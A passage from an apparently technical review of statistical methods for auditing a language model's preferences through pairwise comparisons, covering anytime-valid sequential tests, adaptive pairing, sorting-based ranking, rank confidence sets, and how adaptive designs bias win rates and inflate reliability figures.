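An auditor can also save calls by moving on as soon as the answer for a pair is clear. But if the model has no preference, an auditor who runs a significance test after every few calls and stops at the first result significant at the 5% level will wrongly find one far more than 5% of the time.

### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the auditor runs it once. If the auditor repeats the test as data come in and stops at the first significant result, the overall chance of a false alarm is higher. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the error rates for equally spaced tests on normally distributed data, and the stricter level for each test that brings the overall rate back to 5%.

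| Looks | Overall error rate at 5% per look | Level per look that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |
| 100 | 37% | – |
| 1,000 | 53% | – |

If an auditor tests for a preference after every answer and never stops asking, a false alarm is certain: two equally preferred items will eventually look unequal. A forced choice between such items is like a fair coin toss. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) simulated fair coin tosses and found that testing after every toss gave a false alarm in 10% of runs by the 20th toss, 17% by the 50th and 23% by the 100th. If an audit contained 1,000 exact ties and the auditor tested each one after every call, about 230 would look like preferences within 100 calls each. A single test after the last call would produce at most about 50 false alarms. Adaptive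 designs are especially prone to this problem because they keep returning to near-ties.

Pocock's correction works if the auditor fixes the number of looks in advance. A program that checks after every call and keeps querying while the result is unclear needs an anytime-valid test instead, which keeps the error rate within its set limit however often the auditor looks and whenever the auditor stops.

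### Evidence as a bet

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before every call, bets that the language model will pick item i over item j. If the model has no preference or prefers j, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler is unlikely to get rich. A large fortune is therefore evidence that the model prefers i. Statisticians call such a fortune an e-process. It changes after each call as follows:

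- If i wins, multiply the fortune by 2ν.
- If j wins, multiply it by 2(1 − ν).

The number ν sets the size of the bet and lies between ½ and 1. If p is the probability that i wins, the average multiplier is

2νp + 2(1 − ν)(1 − p) = 1 + 4(ν − ½)(p − ½),

which is at most 1 whenever p is at most ½. Ville's inequality, from 1939, then caps the chance that the fortune ever reaches 1/α at α. For an error rate of 5%, the threshold is 20. Because the inequality covers every moment at once, the auditor can look after every call.

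The auditor runs two e-processes, one for bets on each item, and stops when either reaches the threshold. For example, with ν = 0.75, a correct bet multiplies the fortune by 1.5 and a wrong one halves it.

| Call | Winner | Fortune betting on i | Fortune betting on j |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | i | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | j | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 4 | i | 1.69 | 0.19 |
| 5 | i | 2.53 | 0.09 |
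| 6 | i | 3.80 | 0.05 |
| 7 | i | 5.70 | 0.02 |
| 8 | i | 8.54 | 0.01 |
| 9 | i | 12.8 | 0.01 |
| 10 | i | 19.2 | 0.00 |
| 11 | i | 28.8 | 0.00 |

The auditor stops after the 11th call and reports a preference for i. An ordinary two-sided test, repeated after every call, would have stopped after the ninth, so the guarantee required two extra calls. The guarantee covers only the verdict. The observed win rate of 10 in 11 is probably too high, because the auditor stopped at a moment that favoured i.

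If the model prefers one of the two items, only the bet on the other item can produce a wrong verdict, so a threshold of 1/α is enough. If the two items are exactly tied, either bet can produce a wrong verdict, so the auditor needs a threshold of 2/α, which is 40 when α is 5%, to keep the chance of any verdict at or below 5%. With an exact tie, the bets may never reach the threshold, so the auditor also needs a cap on the number of calls and a third possible result, "undecided".

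The size of the bet affects how soon the test stops, but not its error rate. The best choice is ν = p, which makes the logarithm of the fortune grow on average by d(p, ½) per call, the same divergence that governs the search for a favourite. The test then takes about ln(1/α)/d(p, ½) calls, or 8 at p = 0.9 and 149 at p = 0.6. If the bet is too large, the fortune can shrink even when the gambler backs the right item. With ν = 0.75 and p = 0.6, it typically shrinks by about 3% per call. A practical program therefore estimates ν from the answers so far.

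The guarantee also holds only if the answers are independent, so the auditor should vary the prompt between calls. With ν = 0.75, repeating a single prompt at temperature 0 would take one of the two fortunes past 20 in eight calls.

### Choosing the prompt for each comparison

Some wordings may bring out a preference more clearly than others, so they could be chosen adaptively too. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, November 2026) does this for a related problem, ranking language models by recorded votes on which of two models answered a prompt better. These votes are judgements of answers, not a model's own preferences, but the structure is similar, with the language models as the items and the prompts as the wordings.

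The aim is to find which model wins more often over a target distribution of prompts. Let w(x) be the target share of prompt x and π(x) the chance that model i wins on it. To gather evidence for i as fast as possible, the program should draw prompt x with a probability q(x) proportional to

w(x) × (ν / (1 − ν))^π(x).

The rule for i favours prompts on which i is likely to win, and the rule for j does the same for j. The program mixes the two rules in proportion to the two fortunes. This sampling would bias the comparison on its own, so after each vote the program also multiplies both fortunes by an importance weight, w(x)/q(x), which makes votes on over-sampled prompts count for less. The error guarantee then holds however bad the predictions of π(x) are.

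Suppose an audit has two equally important wordings, and item i wins 90% of calls with one and 60% with the other. With ν = 0.75, the rule for i uses the first wording for 58% of calls. A win multiplies the fortune by 1.29 with the first wording and by 1.79 with the second, instead of by 1.5 for both. Even if the auditor knew both win rates exactly, the expected number of calls would fall by only about 9% at a strict error rate. If all wordings gave the same win rate, choosing between them would not reduce the number of calls.

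Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report larger savings, about 27%, in a simulation with 10,000 prompts. On real votes, they had Gemini 3.6 Flash predict which prompts would separate two models. The votes came from UltraFeedback and from LMArena and PPE, which both hold people's votes from a public website. The table shows how often each method needed fewer votes than drawing prompts uniformly.

| Method | LMArena | PPE | UltraFeedback |
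|---|---|---|---|
| Their rule, with predictions by Gemini | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Most uncertain prompts, with a simpler predictor | 12% | 38% | 17% |
| Most uncertain prompts, with predictions by Gemini | 35% | 41% | 68% |

The main rule's advantage is small, and on LMArena it is within about one standard error of an even split. Favoring the prompts whose winner is hardest to predict did worse than uniform sampling in five of the six tests, and in the sixth its verdicts were about two points less accurate than the main rule's.

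The aim here is only to determine which side is ahead on average, whereas close contests reveal the most about the size of the gap. A prompt with even odds is equally likely to multiply the fortune by 1.5 or 0.5, so over many such calls the fortune typically shrinks by about 13% per call. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), who test one model at a time in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that uniform sampling sometimes beats more adaptive choices of question.

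Using a language model to predict which prompts will be decisive makes little sense in a preference audit. Gemini was called once for every vote, and by the published totals it took between 1.6 and 4.5 calls to save one vote. At $0.02 to $0.10 per vote saved, this is well worth the money when a person casts the vote. In an audit, each vote is a short call to a model, and the selection prompts, at 4,700 to 43,000 tokens each, would cost more than the answers they save. An auditor with a few wordings could run a pilot to estimate which are decisive, or draw them at random.

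At temperature 0, each prompt always gets the same answer. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues construct an example of this kind in which the error rate stays under control but the expected number of votes is infinite. An auditor with only a few fixed prompts can avoid the problem by using each prompt once instead of running a test.

### The stopping rule inside a sort

To rank a whole list, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues run merge sort or quicksort and use the sequential test to decide each comparison. The sorting algorithm requests a pair, the test collects votes until one fortune reaches its threshold, and the algorithm receives only the winner. If it requests the same pair again, it gets the stored result.

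If the error tolerances of all the pairs a sorting algorithm might request add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ it produces the same order as it would with perfect answers. Merge sort makes at most 1,345 comparisons on 200 items, so an auditor who wants 95% confidence in the whole order could give each comparison a tolerance of 0.05/1,345. This raises the stopping threshold for each comparison from 20 to 26,900.

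Equal tolerances are wasteful, because a stricter threshold costs far more calls on a near-tie than on a clear pair. Let Gᵢⱼ be the average growth of the log fortune per call for a pair, and Δᵢⱼ = |2pᵢⱼ − 1| the strength of the preference. Minimising the total of ln(1/αᵢⱼ)/Gᵢⱼ under a limited error budget gives

αᵢⱼ = 1 / (Gᵢⱼ(ξΔᵢⱼ + ζ)),

up to a maximum. The constants ξ and ζ make the tolerances fit two budgets, one for the number of errors and one that counts errors on strong preferences more heavily. Near-ties get looser tolerances on both grounds: they are expensive to settle, and getting them wrong does little harm.

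For example, suppose nine pairs have a preference probability of 0.8, one has 0.55, and the total error allowed is 10%. Allowing 1% for each pair requires about 1,130 calls. Allowing 8.1% for the near-tie and 0.21% for each of the others reduces this to about 790.

In the experiments, a pilot of 20 votes per pair provided the estimates of G and Δ, and these votes counted towards the total. The table shows each method's ranking quality (the average share of votes that agree with the ranking), followed by the share of all recorded votes that the method used.

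| Method | LMArena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort, adaptive tolerances | 61.0, using 9.7% | 59.3, using 21.8% | 74.7, using 6.8% |
| Merge sort, adaptive tolerances | 60.1, using 9.7% | 58.3, using 21.7% | 74.5, using 7.6% |
| Quicksort, 5% for every pair | 61.9, using 15.0% | 58.4, using 29.7% | 74.9, using 11.5% |
| Merge sort, 5% for every pair | 60.8, using 14.4% | 59.2, using 28.1% | 75.0, using 12.2% |
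| Active ranking | 59.8, using 72.9% | 57.4, using 51.8% | 65.4, using 64.8% |
| Bradley-Terry fit | 62.6, using 100% | 59.8, using 100% | 75.0, using 100% |

Sorting came close to the fit on the full data while using only 7% to 22% of the votes. Active ranking, an elimination algorithm by Heckel and colleagues that uses cautious margins, needed 52% to 73% of the votes and produced the worst rankings on all three collections.

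The quality scores differ less than the rankings do because even a random order scores 50. On LMArena, the full fit scores 12.6 points higher than a random order, and merge sort with adaptive tolerances loses 2.5 of those points, a fifth of the gain. On UltraFeedback, it loses only 0.5 of the 25 points gained.

Some of the saving comes from accepting more errors. The maximum tolerance was 0.99, which lets a test end after one or two answers. When every pair got the average of the adaptive tolerances, quicksort used 11.1% of the votes on LMArena. Looser tests therefore account for most of the fall from 15.0% to 9.7% there, and unequal tolerances account for the rest. On UltraFeedback, quicksort used 11.9% of the votes in the same check, so the whole saving came from unequal tolerances.

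The percentages also depend on how many votes the collections hold. One ranking of the 46 LMArena models took about 9,100 votes, or nearly nine for each of the 1,035 possible pairs. By that measure the method still needs many votes, and the paper includes no test of how well a Bradley-Terry model would do with 9,100 votes on random pairs. The parts worth reusing in an audit are the sequential test and the unequal tolerances, which apply to any source of independent answers.

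### Guarantees for a whole ranking

A sorting algorithm returns a complete order, including pairs it ordered on weak evidence or never compared directly. Several methods from 2026 instead add a preference to a list only once the data support it, and they limit the chance that the list ever contains an error.

*Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces such a method, SERPANT, for pairwise votes. It keeps an e-process for each direction of every pair and uses a tournament to choose further comparisons. To cover all the tests at once, it multiplies the threshold by the number of tests. Two hundred items have 39,800 directions, so the threshold at 95% confidence is 796,000. The table shows the approximate average number of calls per pair when the bet is ideal.

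| Preference probability | One pair (threshold 20) | Merge sort (26,900) | All pairs (796,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 28 | 37 |
| 0.80 | 16 | 53 | 70 |
| 0.60 | 149 | 507 | 675 |
| 0.55 | 598 | 2,037 | 2,713 |

One call can at most double a fortune, so it takes at least 20 calls to pass 796,000. The exhaustive audit makes ten calls per pair, so this test could not certify any preference from a pair's own answers, even if all ten agreed. When Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues gave SERPANT as many votes as their quicksort had used, it resolved none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6% on PPE and 37% on UltraFeedback. The comparison is uneven, however, because SERPANT guarantees every preference it reports and the quicksort, with its loose tolerances, does not.

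Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, learn more from the same evidence by testing whole orders. They score language models on shared test questions and keep an e-process for each direction of every pair. For each possible order, including those with ties, they average the e-processes that should stay small if that order is true, and discard the order when the average reaches 1/α. They report only what holds in every remaining order. Eight items have 545,835 possible orders, so longer lists need a shortcut, which also counts indirect evidence through third items.

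In a simulation with six equally good models, where the results were checked 200 times per run, ordinary rank intervals were wrong in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to construct them. Khosravi and Huo's method was wrong in 1.6%. When the results were checked only once, at a planned point, the ordinary intervals had acceptable error rates of 3.3% and 3.6%.

The method can also drop a model once there is enough data to answer the question about it. Identifying the top three of 395 models on the exam benchmark MMLU took 6.2% of a full evaluation, because most of the models were far from third place and the method could drop them early.

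An auditor could adapt this method to pairwise choices, which it does not cover. In each round, a program would draw one opponent and one prompt at random and compare every item with that opponent. An item scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ when it is the opponent itself, so ranking the items by average score puts them in Borda order. A full round of 200 items takes 199 calls, and later rounds take fewer as items drop out.

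An auditor may have a narrower question, such as whether a particular nationality is among the ten the model values most. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, test such questions directly and query only the models that still matter for the answer. With 15 models, deciding whether one was in the top five took 46% to 68% fewer queries than with Khosravi and Huo's method with early dropping, and finding all five took 36% to 38% fewer. Their method for finding the top group starts from every possible group, of which there are 3,003 when choosing five models from 15 but about 2 × 10¹⁶ when choosing ten items from 200, so an audit of that size would need a shortcut here too.

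All these guarantees depend on how the auditor collects the answers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* that runs with different random seeds aren't independent if they share a cache or other state at the provider. For instance, one cached answer would count several times. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) applies anytime-valid inference to repeated answers from a single language model, which are closer to the data in a preference audit than votes or exam scores are.

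### Confidence sets for ranks and partial orders

An auditor who fixes the number of calls in advance can use ordinary confidence sets for ranks. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) builds them from confidence intervals for score differences, because an item's rank depends on how its score compares with the others. An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number clearly below it. A marginal set has, say, a 95% probability of covering the rank of one item chosen beforehand. Simultaneous sets are wider because they have that probability of covering the ranks of all items at once.

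The sets can be wide even after many calls. Suppose the auditor has 200 items spread evenly over six Bradley-Terry units and asks about every pair in both orders, which takes 39,800 calls. For an item in the middle of the list, a simple correction for multiple comparisons gives a marginal set that reaches about 22 places in each direction. The simultaneous set reaches about 28, so an item ranked 100th could be anywhere from about 72nd to 128th.

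Publishing a single order from such data overstates what the auditor knows. The auditor can instead publish a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves the others open. For example, the data on four items might support only the conclusions that the model prefers A to C, A to D, and B to D.

| Item | Clearly above it | Clearly below it | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | C, D | 1–2 |
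| B | none | D | 1–3 |
| C | A | none | 2–4 |
| D | A, B | none | 3–4 |

Of the 24 ways to rank four items without ties, five agree with all three statements. In *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) show all such orders in one drawing, a Hasse diagram. It places preferred items higher and omits any line implied by the others.

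The model may prefer one item to another even when the comparison between them is unresolved. In the example, the comparisons of A with B and of B with C are unresolved, yet the model prefers A to C, which would be impossible if unresolved meant equal. Grouping items into tiers can hide unresolved comparisons. Khosravi and Huo define an item's tier as one more than the length of the longest chain of supported preferences above it. This puts A and B in tier 1 and C and D in tier 2, although the data don't show that the model prefers B to C. It also puts an item that the auditor has hardly asked about in tier 1.

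The PPE votes show why it is worth leaving some pairs undecided. Among the top ten models, an ordinary test on all the votes did not establish which model was ahead in 23 of the 45 pairs. The adaptive merge sort ordered those pairs anyway. Its ranking disagreed with the full data on ten of the 45 pairs, and nine of those ten were among the 23 that the test left undecided.

An auditor can also decide in advance to ignore small preferences. Gao and colleagues certify only leads larger than a chosen margin. In a preference audit, this could mean betting against "the model picks i at most 55% of the time" instead of "at most 50%". If the model actually picks i 80% of the time, rejecting the 55% claim takes about 22 calls, compared with 16 for the 50% claim.

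Showing that a pair is a near-tie takes two more bets, one against a preference of 55% or more for i and one against the same preference for j. Even when the pair is exactly tied, it takes at least 600 calls on average for both bets to succeed. In practice, an auditor can therefore report most close pairs only as "unresolved after 100 calls."

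## How adaptive pairing distorts scores and reliability figures

A test can keep its error rate and still overstate the win rate, as when item i had won 10 of 11 calls when the test stopped. The choice of pairs can also distort results, even if every answer is independent and the Bradley-Terry model is true. Win rates tend to be too low when a program gives more calls to items that have done well. Fitted scores tend to spread too far apart when the program pairs items of similar apparent strength, and this also inflates the usual measure of reliability.

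### Win rates that come out too low

Suppose an item wins half of its calls. The auditor tests it once, and tests it a second time only if it wins.

| First call | Second call | Probability | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| Win | Loss | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Win | Win | 0.25 | 1 |

The average estimate is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.375, although the true win rate is 0.5. The estimate is too low on average because a win on the first call leads to a second call that can lower it, while a loss leads to no second call that could raise it.

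Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens whenever the rule for choosing the next item meets two conditions:

- **Exploit.** If the program would choose an item with a given average so far, it would also choose that item with a higher average from the same number of tests, all else being equal.
- **Independence of irrelevant options.** When the program doesn't choose an item, that item's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

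Under these conditions, each item's expected average is at or below its true mean at any time fixed in advance. It equals the true mean only if the number of tests doesn't depend on the item's own results. With two items, the first condition is enough.

Nie and colleagues work out the bias for a program that tests two items once each and gives a third test to the one that is ahead, or to item 1 if they are level. If the items succeed with probabilities μ₁ and μ₂, the bias for item 1 is

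−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂.

When item 2 always succeeds, item 1 gets the third test only if it has also succeeded. With μ₁ = 0.5, the formula gives −0.125, the same shortfall as in the table.

The bias can be as large as the differences an auditor wants to measure. Nie and colleagues simulated sampling from two normal distributions whose means were 0.25 apart. Averaged over many runs, the biases were between −0.25 and −0.29 after eight samples. A program that always sampled the current leader still had an average bias of −0.2 after 1,000 samples, because it never went back to a distribution whose first samples were low. With five distributions, the most common outcome was three estimates that were too low.

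An audit can meet both conditions if the program always tests the item with the highest share of wins or the highest upper confidence bound, and picks its opponents at random. Each item's share of wins then estimates its Borda score. The theorem doesn't cover rules that use earlier results to choose both items in a pair, because an item with a good record then also faces stronger opponents.

### When the bias points the other way

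Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give a formula that holds for any rule:

bias = −Cov(observed mean, number of tests) / expected number of tests.

In the smallest case, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tests is 1.5, which again gives −0.125. If the auditor instead repeats the test only after a loss, the covariance changes sign and the expected estimate rises to 0.625.

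Elimination by Borda score produces both errors. It tends to overestimate items in the top group, because it stops comparing them after a run of good results, and to underestimate items in the bottom group, because it stops comparing them after a run of bad ones. Rules that ask again about near-ties also push estimates away from 0.5. Suppose an auditor asks about a pair twice, and twice more only if the answers are split. If the true preference probability is 0.6, the expected estimate is 0.62, and if it is 0.8, the expected estimate is 0.85.

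Stopping early and reporting the winner's score add further upward bias. If an auditor tests an item until its first win, an item with a true win rate of 0.5 will have an estimated win rate of 0.69 on average. If 200 items are equally good, the highest observed score will be about 2.7 standard errors too high on average.

Shin and colleagues consider the title of Nie and colleagues' paper misleading for practitioners, because the paper's result applies to an item and a time chosen in advance. They prove that lil'UCB, a standard algorithm for finding the best option, overestimates the option it reports, even though it tests promising options more often. If an auditor publishes a model's favourite item, its win rate will therefore probably be too high, while items that the program stopped testing early may have win rates that are too low.

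### How early luck stretches the scale

Pairing similar items causes a different problem, which affects Bradley-Terry scores even if every item gets the same number of calls. Suppose a language model has no preference among four items, A, B, C and D. For simplicity, suppose also that every match consists of four calls and ends 3–1 by chance.

1. In the first round, A beats B and C beats D.
2. The program now believes that A and C are strong and that B and D are weak, so it pairs A with C and B with D.
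3. One of the two winners has to win again, and one of the two losers has to lose again. Say that A beats C and B beats D.
4. A 3–1 result corresponds to a score gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.1. The fit puts A 1.1 above C and C 1.1 above D, so A ends up 2.2 above D.

The fitted model predicts that A would beat D 90% of the time, though the two were never compared and the true figure is 50%. If D beats B instead, the bottom item is B. A beat B only 3–1 when they were compared, so the gap between top and bottom is smaller, about 1.8. The gap averages 2.0 over the four possible outcomes of the second round.

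If the program had paired winners with losers instead, luck could have cancelled out. D might have beaten A, and B might have beaten C, leaving all four items with equal scores. The gap between the top and bottom scores averages 1.2 over the four possible outcomes of that second round.

Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain why this distortion is easy to miss. Given the same answers, a Bradley-Terry fit returns the same scores however the program chose the pairs. But adaptive pairing makes answers that produce extreme scores more likely. When two strong items are compared, one has to win, and beating a strong opponent raises its score a lot. With enough calls per pair, the items' win rates against each other would correct this, but many designs make only a few.

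One simulation study compared random pairing with the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs items with equal or nearly equal numbers of wins. Each simulation ran for 20 rounds with 100 items whose scores had a standard deviation of 2, and was repeated 1,000 times for each combination of pairing rule and score distribution. Random pairing produced little bias with a standard penalty on extreme scores. Swiss pairing made weak items' scores too low and strong items' scores too high, though one less common penalty removed much of the error.

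### High reliability from random answers

Most of the evidence on this problem comes from education, where teachers or examiners compare pupils' work in pairs. Studies in this field report scale separation reliability (SSR). *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma) calculates SSR as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared standard error to the variance of the fitted scores.

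If the scores have a standard deviation of 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, SSR is 0.95. An early trial of adaptive pairing had roughly these figures, according to *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021). Twenty-eight judges compared 357 design portfolios using less than 6% of the possible pairs. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported an SSR of 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

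The formula treats any spread in the fitted scores beyond their standard errors as real. Stretching every score by the same factor, with the standard errors unchanged, therefore raises SSR without improving the ranking. Crompvoets and colleagues compare SSR with the squared correlation between fitted and true scores. Stretching doesn't affect this benchmark, but researchers can calculate it only in simulations.

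In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) tested SSR by simulating adaptive sessions, in which objects of similar apparent quality were more likely to be paired. Adaptive pairing substantially inflated SSR, which could exceed 0.8 even on random data, where the correct value is 0 because the objects have no real order.

A rough calculation shows how chance alone can produce a high SSR. If every answer is a coin toss and each item has 20 random opponents, the fitted scores have a standard deviation of about 0.46. Their standard errors are equally large, so SSR is close to 0. Under Swiss pairing, the standard errors hardly change, but the standard deviation of the scores rises to about 1.2 and SSR to about 0.85. More rounds would shrink the scores and their standard errors together, so SSR would stay high.

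In other settings, SSR has been a better guide to agreement between judges. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 26 and 101 sets of comparisons, in which it was a good one. One of the meta-analyses suggests about ten comparisons per item, while Crompvoets and colleagues recommend 41, because it takes many comparisons to estimate the variance of the scores accurately. For 200 items, these come to 1,000 and 4,100 calls, since each call compares two items.

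### A test with real essays

Alastair Pollitt, who developed adaptive comparative judgement, objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real data. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello therefore compared adaptive and random pairing on the same 150 English essays from GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. A different group of GCSE examiners judged the essays under each method.

The adaptive program started with nearly random pairs and gradually moved to the most informative ones. As a yardstick, judges from the adaptive study also compared almost every possible pair among 20 of the essays. Hamilton and Tawn give these details and the spread of the fitted scores:

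| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |

The adaptive scale was about three times as wide as the scale from the combined data. If two essays are one standard deviation apart, the combined scores predict that the better one wins 82% of comparisons, while the adaptive scores predict 99%. Part of the extra width comes from fitting the scores without a penalty. But when Hamilton and Tawn added the field's most common penalty, the adaptive standard deviation was still 3.76, compared with 1.45 for the combined data.

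*The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a scale separation reliability (SSR) of 0.97 for the adaptive study, 0.82 by the all-pairs yardstick and 0.70 for random pairing. The final analysis raised the last two figures to 0.84 and 0.72. Correcting the scale therefore increased the estimated share of error in the adaptive scores from 3% to 16%.

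Even the corrected figure seems to favour adaptive pairing. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, raising reliability from 0.72 to 0.84 with random pairs would take about twice as many judgements. However, scores from the random study agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's mark for the same essay and with the mark for a different essay. The difference was small and the two studies had different judges, so this doesn't show that random pairing was better. But the marks provide no outside evidence that adaptive pairing made the scores more accurate.

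### What the developers changed

Digital Assess, the company behind the adaptive tool, found a similar problem in its own work. Kimbell describes a test in which two panels of judges ranked the same essays for the International Baccalaureate. SSR was 0.95. If that were the true reliability and both panels judged by the same standards, their scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but they correlated at 0.64. In two earlier tests with mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, closer to the SSR of about 0.9.

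Two researchers on the software team, Rangel-Smith and Lynch, then simulated sessions with 100 objects and 40 rounds, repeating each setting 40 times. They accepted that adaptive pairing can inflate SSR. The inflation was worst in the first ten rounds and when judges could not distinguish the objects well. But when judges could distinguish them well, adaptive pairing reached high true reliability about ten rounds earlier than random pairing.

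Rangel-Smith and Lynch's solution was to make the program less adaptive. It originally aimed for pairs 0.67 Bradley-Terry units apart, where the better item wins two times out of three. They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 units, and advised users not to trust SSR before 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds should remove the inflation. Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using, since random pairs give a secure result with somewhat more judging.

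This question matters for an audit of 200 items. Comparing two items 0.67 units apart provides 90% as much information as comparing two exactly tied items. The figure is 60% at 1.5 units and 28% at 2.5 units. Random pairs average 51% when scores are spread evenly over six units. The recommended gap of 1.5 units therefore loses most of the advantage over random pairs, and the recommended gap of 2.5 units loses all of it.

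The tool's current owner still recommends using SSR to guide a session. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* advises users to watch SSR live and add rounds only if it hasn't reached their target. This is risky without a minimum number of rounds, because SSR is most inflated early on, and users who see a high value then may be tempted to stop. The knowledge-gradient rule KG-SSR raises a related problem. It chooses pairs to increase a figure of this kind, so an auditor who uses it needs a different measure to judge the result.

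### Effects on the order, the gaps and the exchange rates

Stretching all scores by the same factor changes neither their order nor Kendall's tau. Giving items unequal numbers of calls distorts the order more. Suppose two items have a true win rate of 0.5, but the program always tests the first twice and tests the second again only if it wins its first test. The expected estimate is 0.5 for the first item and 0.375 for the second. Ranking by estimated win rate would then tend to put the second item lower, although their true win rates are equal.

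Chance distorts the gaps between scores more easily than their order, and how much it can widen them depends on the number of calls. By the same rough calculation for Swiss pairing, a model that answered at random would get scores with a standard deviation of about 1.2 at 20 calls per item, 0.9 at 40, and 0.2 at the 720 calls that Mazeika and colleagues make for each outcome. If the real scores have a standard deviation of 1.7, chance is a serious problem at 20 calls and a minor one at 720. These figures assume that the calls are independent. If an auditor repeats one prompt at temperature 0, 720 calls can leave as much chance variation in the scores as a few dozen independent calls would.

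Overstated gaps also lead to overconfident predictions. A program that uses pseudolabels would then accept more of them, which can widen the estimated gaps further. Measures such as decisiveness, which Nutter and colleagues calculate from fitted probabilities, would be too high. A model that had become indifferent might still look moderately decisive, so an audit could underestimate the damage from training.

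Inflated scores don't always distort exchange rates, which depend on (b₁ − b₂)/a, the difference in height between two utility curves divided by their slope. If every score is twice as large as it should be, the numerator and denominator both double and the exchange rate stays the same. But luck rarely widens all the gaps between scores equally. With a slope of 0.73 and a true difference of 1 between b₁ and b₂, the exchange rate is 3.9. If early luck raises the difference to 1.5 without changing the slope, the rate becomes 7.8.

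Reporting the exchange rate for the two countries that look furthest apart adds selection bias. Among 40 countries, noise has probably pushed the highest estimate up and the lowest down, so the largest exchange rate in a table is likely to be too large, even if the pairs were chosen at random.

### Claims that a model's preferences are coherent

An auditor may want to conclude that a language model has coherent preferences, meaning that one set of scores accounts for its choices. After adaptive pairing, a high SSR and a wide spread of fitted scores are both poor evidence for this, because choices made by coin toss can produce either one.

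Held-out accuracy on random pairs is much better evidence. A language model that answers at random will agree with the fitted ranking on about half of the held-out pairs, even if adaptive pairing has inflated the scores. Mazeika and colleagues ran this control and found that GPT-4o did better than chance but a simulated random model did not. Scale inflation therefore can't explain their main evidence for coherence, though it could still affect the size of the utilities.

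Accuracy measures only whether the predicted winner was right, so it can't reveal stretched gaps. To detect them, the auditor can group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's predictions with the model's answers. If items with a predicted 99% chance of winning win 82% of the time, as a threefold stretch would imply, the gaps are too large, though the order may still be sound.

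### What repeated runs can't reveal

Repeating an adaptive audit is a better check of its reliability than SSR. If the answers are random, separate runs will produce unrelated rankings, even if each run has an SSR of 0.85. The correlation of only 0.64 between the two panels exposed a problem in the same way.

But agreement between runs doesn't reveal an error that recurs in all of them. In the smallest case, one run gives an estimate of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the average over a million runs is almost exactly 0.375. Averaging more runs makes the estimate more stable but no closer to 0.5. If every run stretches the scale threefold, the scores can correlate perfectly across runs and still be three times too large.

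A bias shared by all runs can even increase the agreement between them. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each run adds random error with a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose the design also raises half the items by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5 in every run, regardless of their true scores.

| | Without shared bias | With shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two runs | 0.86 | 0.89 |
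| Correlation of one run with the true scores | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of a five-run average with the true scores | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The runs agree more because they now share a bias. Averaging five runs removes most of the random error but leaves that bias unchanged.

In an audit, such a bias could come from a rule that gives successful items more calls, as in the last phase of Jee and Shaw's film study, or from a fixed wording that favours some items. At temperature 0, even a quirk in one prompt's answer will recur whenever a run repeats that prompt.

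Bramley and Vitello could detect the stretched scale because they compared adaptive pairs with random pairs and an all-pairs subset. An auditor with 200 items could run a similar check by asking about all 190 pairs among 20 of them, ten times in each order, which would take 3,800 calls. The auditor could then compare the score gaps among those 20 items with the gaps from the adaptive audit, provided the wording and temperature are the same.

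## Correcting estimates made from adaptive data

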